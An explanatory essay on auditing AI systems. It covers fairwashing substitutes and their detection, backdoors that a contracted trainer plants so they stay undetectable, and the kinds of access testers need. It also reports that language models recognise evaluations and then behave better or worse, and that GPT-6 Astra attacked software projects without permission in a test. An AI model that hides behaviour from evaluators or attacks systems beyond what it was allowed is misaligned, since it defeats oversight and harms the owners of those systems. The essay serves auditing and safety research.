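A company that publishes a simple substitute for its model, as in fairwashing, gives the auditor much more to check than one explanation. Even so, the substitute's fairness is poor evidence of the company's intentions. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, show that an honest but imperfect substitute also makes an unfair model look fairer. If it reproduces a share T of the model's approvals and turns a share F of its rejections into approvals, and both shares are the same for the two groups, it understates the gap between the groups by

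true gap × (1 + F − T)

In this invented example, the honest substitute reproduces 90% of approvals (T = 0.9) and turns 10% of rejections into approvals (F = 0.1). The dishonest one reproduces 80% of men's approvals and 95% of women's, and it turns 5% of men's rejections and 20% of women's into approvals.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's model | 60% | 40% | 20 points | – |
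| Honest substitute | 58% | 42% | 16 points | 90% |
| Dishonest substitute | 50% | 50% | none | 86% |

Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the underlying model is unfair, but deliberate fairwashing may still be detectable. The dishonest substitute agrees with the model almost as often as the honest one, yet its errors run in opposite directions for men and women. Their method, FRAUD-Detect, measures this difference using only the substitute and real users' data with the decisions they received, so the company doesn't have to give anyone access to the model.

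They also tested it against a company that knew the method and tried to keep its errors similar across groups. To escape detection, the company had to publish a substitute with a gap of more than 10 percentage points, which defeats much of the purpose. An auditor still has to choose a threshold, because even an honest substitute may make more mistakes about one group than another, for instance if that group is small.

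Checking whether the substitute predicts new decisions is less reliable. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* reports that dishonest substitutes can also predict decisions about people outside the group they were built to explain, so agreement on new cases doesn't show that the company's explanation is honest.

### Backdoors

A tester may be unable to detect some hidden behaviour even with the model's complete code. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train its loan model. The firm plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, for example the last digits of the amount. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

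One version works with any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce. If the signatures are secure and the tester can only query the model, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original without the key. A second version is hard to detect even when the tester can inspect the whole model and its training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks that start from random features. The firm follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this efficiently, a tester would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

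These backdoors don't help a bank discriminate against its ordinary applicants. By definition, the altered model has to behave like an honestly trained one on ordinary data, so a bias that honest training would not produce would reveal the alteration. Random testing can correctly establish that a backdoor almost never affects ordinary applications, but it doesn't protect against someone who chooses an application to trigger it.

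Goldwasser and colleagues also describe ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the firm used them correctly, though this takes extra computation and doesn't work well if the bank also depends on the firm's expertise. It could also add random noise to every application before the model processes it, which disrupts the trigger if the noise is larger than the changes the trigger relies on. But if the firm knows how much noise to expect, it can prepare a trigger that survives. Briefly retraining the model doesn't solve the problem either, because signature-based backdoors can survive it.

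### What more access makes possible

| The tester also has | This can expose | This can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A log of real decisions | a special model for auditors; a substitute with suspicious errors | which of two matching features the model used |
| Explanations given to many users | reasons that other decisions contradict | a false reason that no observed decision contradicts |
| Tests chosen after the owner has fixed the model | preparation for particular questions | preparation for a recognizable kind of question |
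| The model's weights | behaviour that depends on who is asking; internal signs that the model recognizes a test | some backdoors |
| Training records | rewards that depended on the explanation; tampering with random numbers | influences that nobody recorded |

In a late-chosen test, the owner gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of the model before the auditor picks the questions. The owner can't change the model afterwards without changing the fingerprint. But keeping the questions secret does little to stop the model from recognizing a test if their style is familiar. Two of the evaluations in the study by Williams and colleagues were private, and GPT-5.2 still recognized them as evaluations 98.9% and 99.5% of the time. In general, it seemed to rely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

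An auditor with the weights can run the model on a private computer, where the company doesn't see the questions. The auditor must then check that the company uses the same weights, for example by running logged cases through them and comparing the decisions. Training records can show whether a grader read the CoT, among other things that can't be learned from the weights, and the auditor can use them for the checks on training rewards described earlier.

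Cryptography could provide some of these assurances without revealing the model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation followed agreed rules while keeping its contents secret. A bank could use one to prove that it computed an explanation from the same model that made the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan called for research into explanations that come with proofs, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs give stronger guarantees than their own method, but current regulation does not support them. The proofs also would not prevent a bank from using the wrapper of Slack and colleagues, because the bank could truthfully prove that it had applied LIME to the wrapped classifier.

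A tester's access to a language model also determines which version of its reasoning they see. Li and colleagues distinguish the model's internal activations, its raw CoT, a summary released in place of the CoT, and the explanation in the final answer. Each step away from the activations can lose information. For instance, a summary may leave out the model's doubts and corrections and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

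Outside testers rarely have the raw CoT or recent conversations. To imitate their situation, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The misbehaviour rates predicted from these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own recent data. For behaviour that graders normally judge using the CoT, hiding the CoT raised the error factor from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Outsiders can therefore get rough estimates of a chatbot's misbehaviour rates, though the researchers did not test this for models that carry out long tasks on their own.

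### Do language models recognize tests?

Much of the evidence comes from what models write in their chains of thought. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Williams and colleagues found metagaming in 0.12% of GPT-5.2's real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of records from standard evaluations, depending on the evaluation.

It is harder to measure whether a model recognizes a test when it doesn't say so. According to *evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, simple classifiers can detect from a model's activations whether a prompt resembles a test, and they work better on larger models. This suggests that larger models represent the difference between tests and other prompts more clearly, but the classifiers may partly be detecting differences in wording, and a model need not act on everything it represents.

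More direct evidence suggests that recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. In one automated test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, indicated in about 13% of cases that it thought it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved more in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognizing tests explained only part of its good results. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about similar work, a researcher reports that removing a model's thoughts about being evaluated from its reasoning increased covert behaviour.

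Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested whether the model would attack software projects without permission. The model often reasoned about whether its surroundings were simulated, sometimes claiming to find flaws in the simulation that did not exist. The institute accepts that this reasoning may have contributed to some of the attacks, but still considers the behaviour dangerous because the model frequently attacked when it was very unsure whether the targets were real.

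Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognized it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The true rate may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, Transformer reported. OpenAI stated in the system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that this model showed even more signs of recognizing evaluations, according to an excerpt quoted by thezvi.

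More realistic tests can reduce the problem. Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios in Petri, its automated tool for testing how models behave, and added a classifier that checks for realism. Both changes made ten models less likely to show that they recognized a test.

Tests of a CoT's faithfulness need the same care. Few people outside research attach a Stanford professor's opinion to an exam question, so a model could learn to admit an opinion's influence only in prompts of that kind. A tester could instead take real conversations in which users gave their own opinion before asking a question, and replay them with and without the opinion, so that both versions resemble ordinary use.
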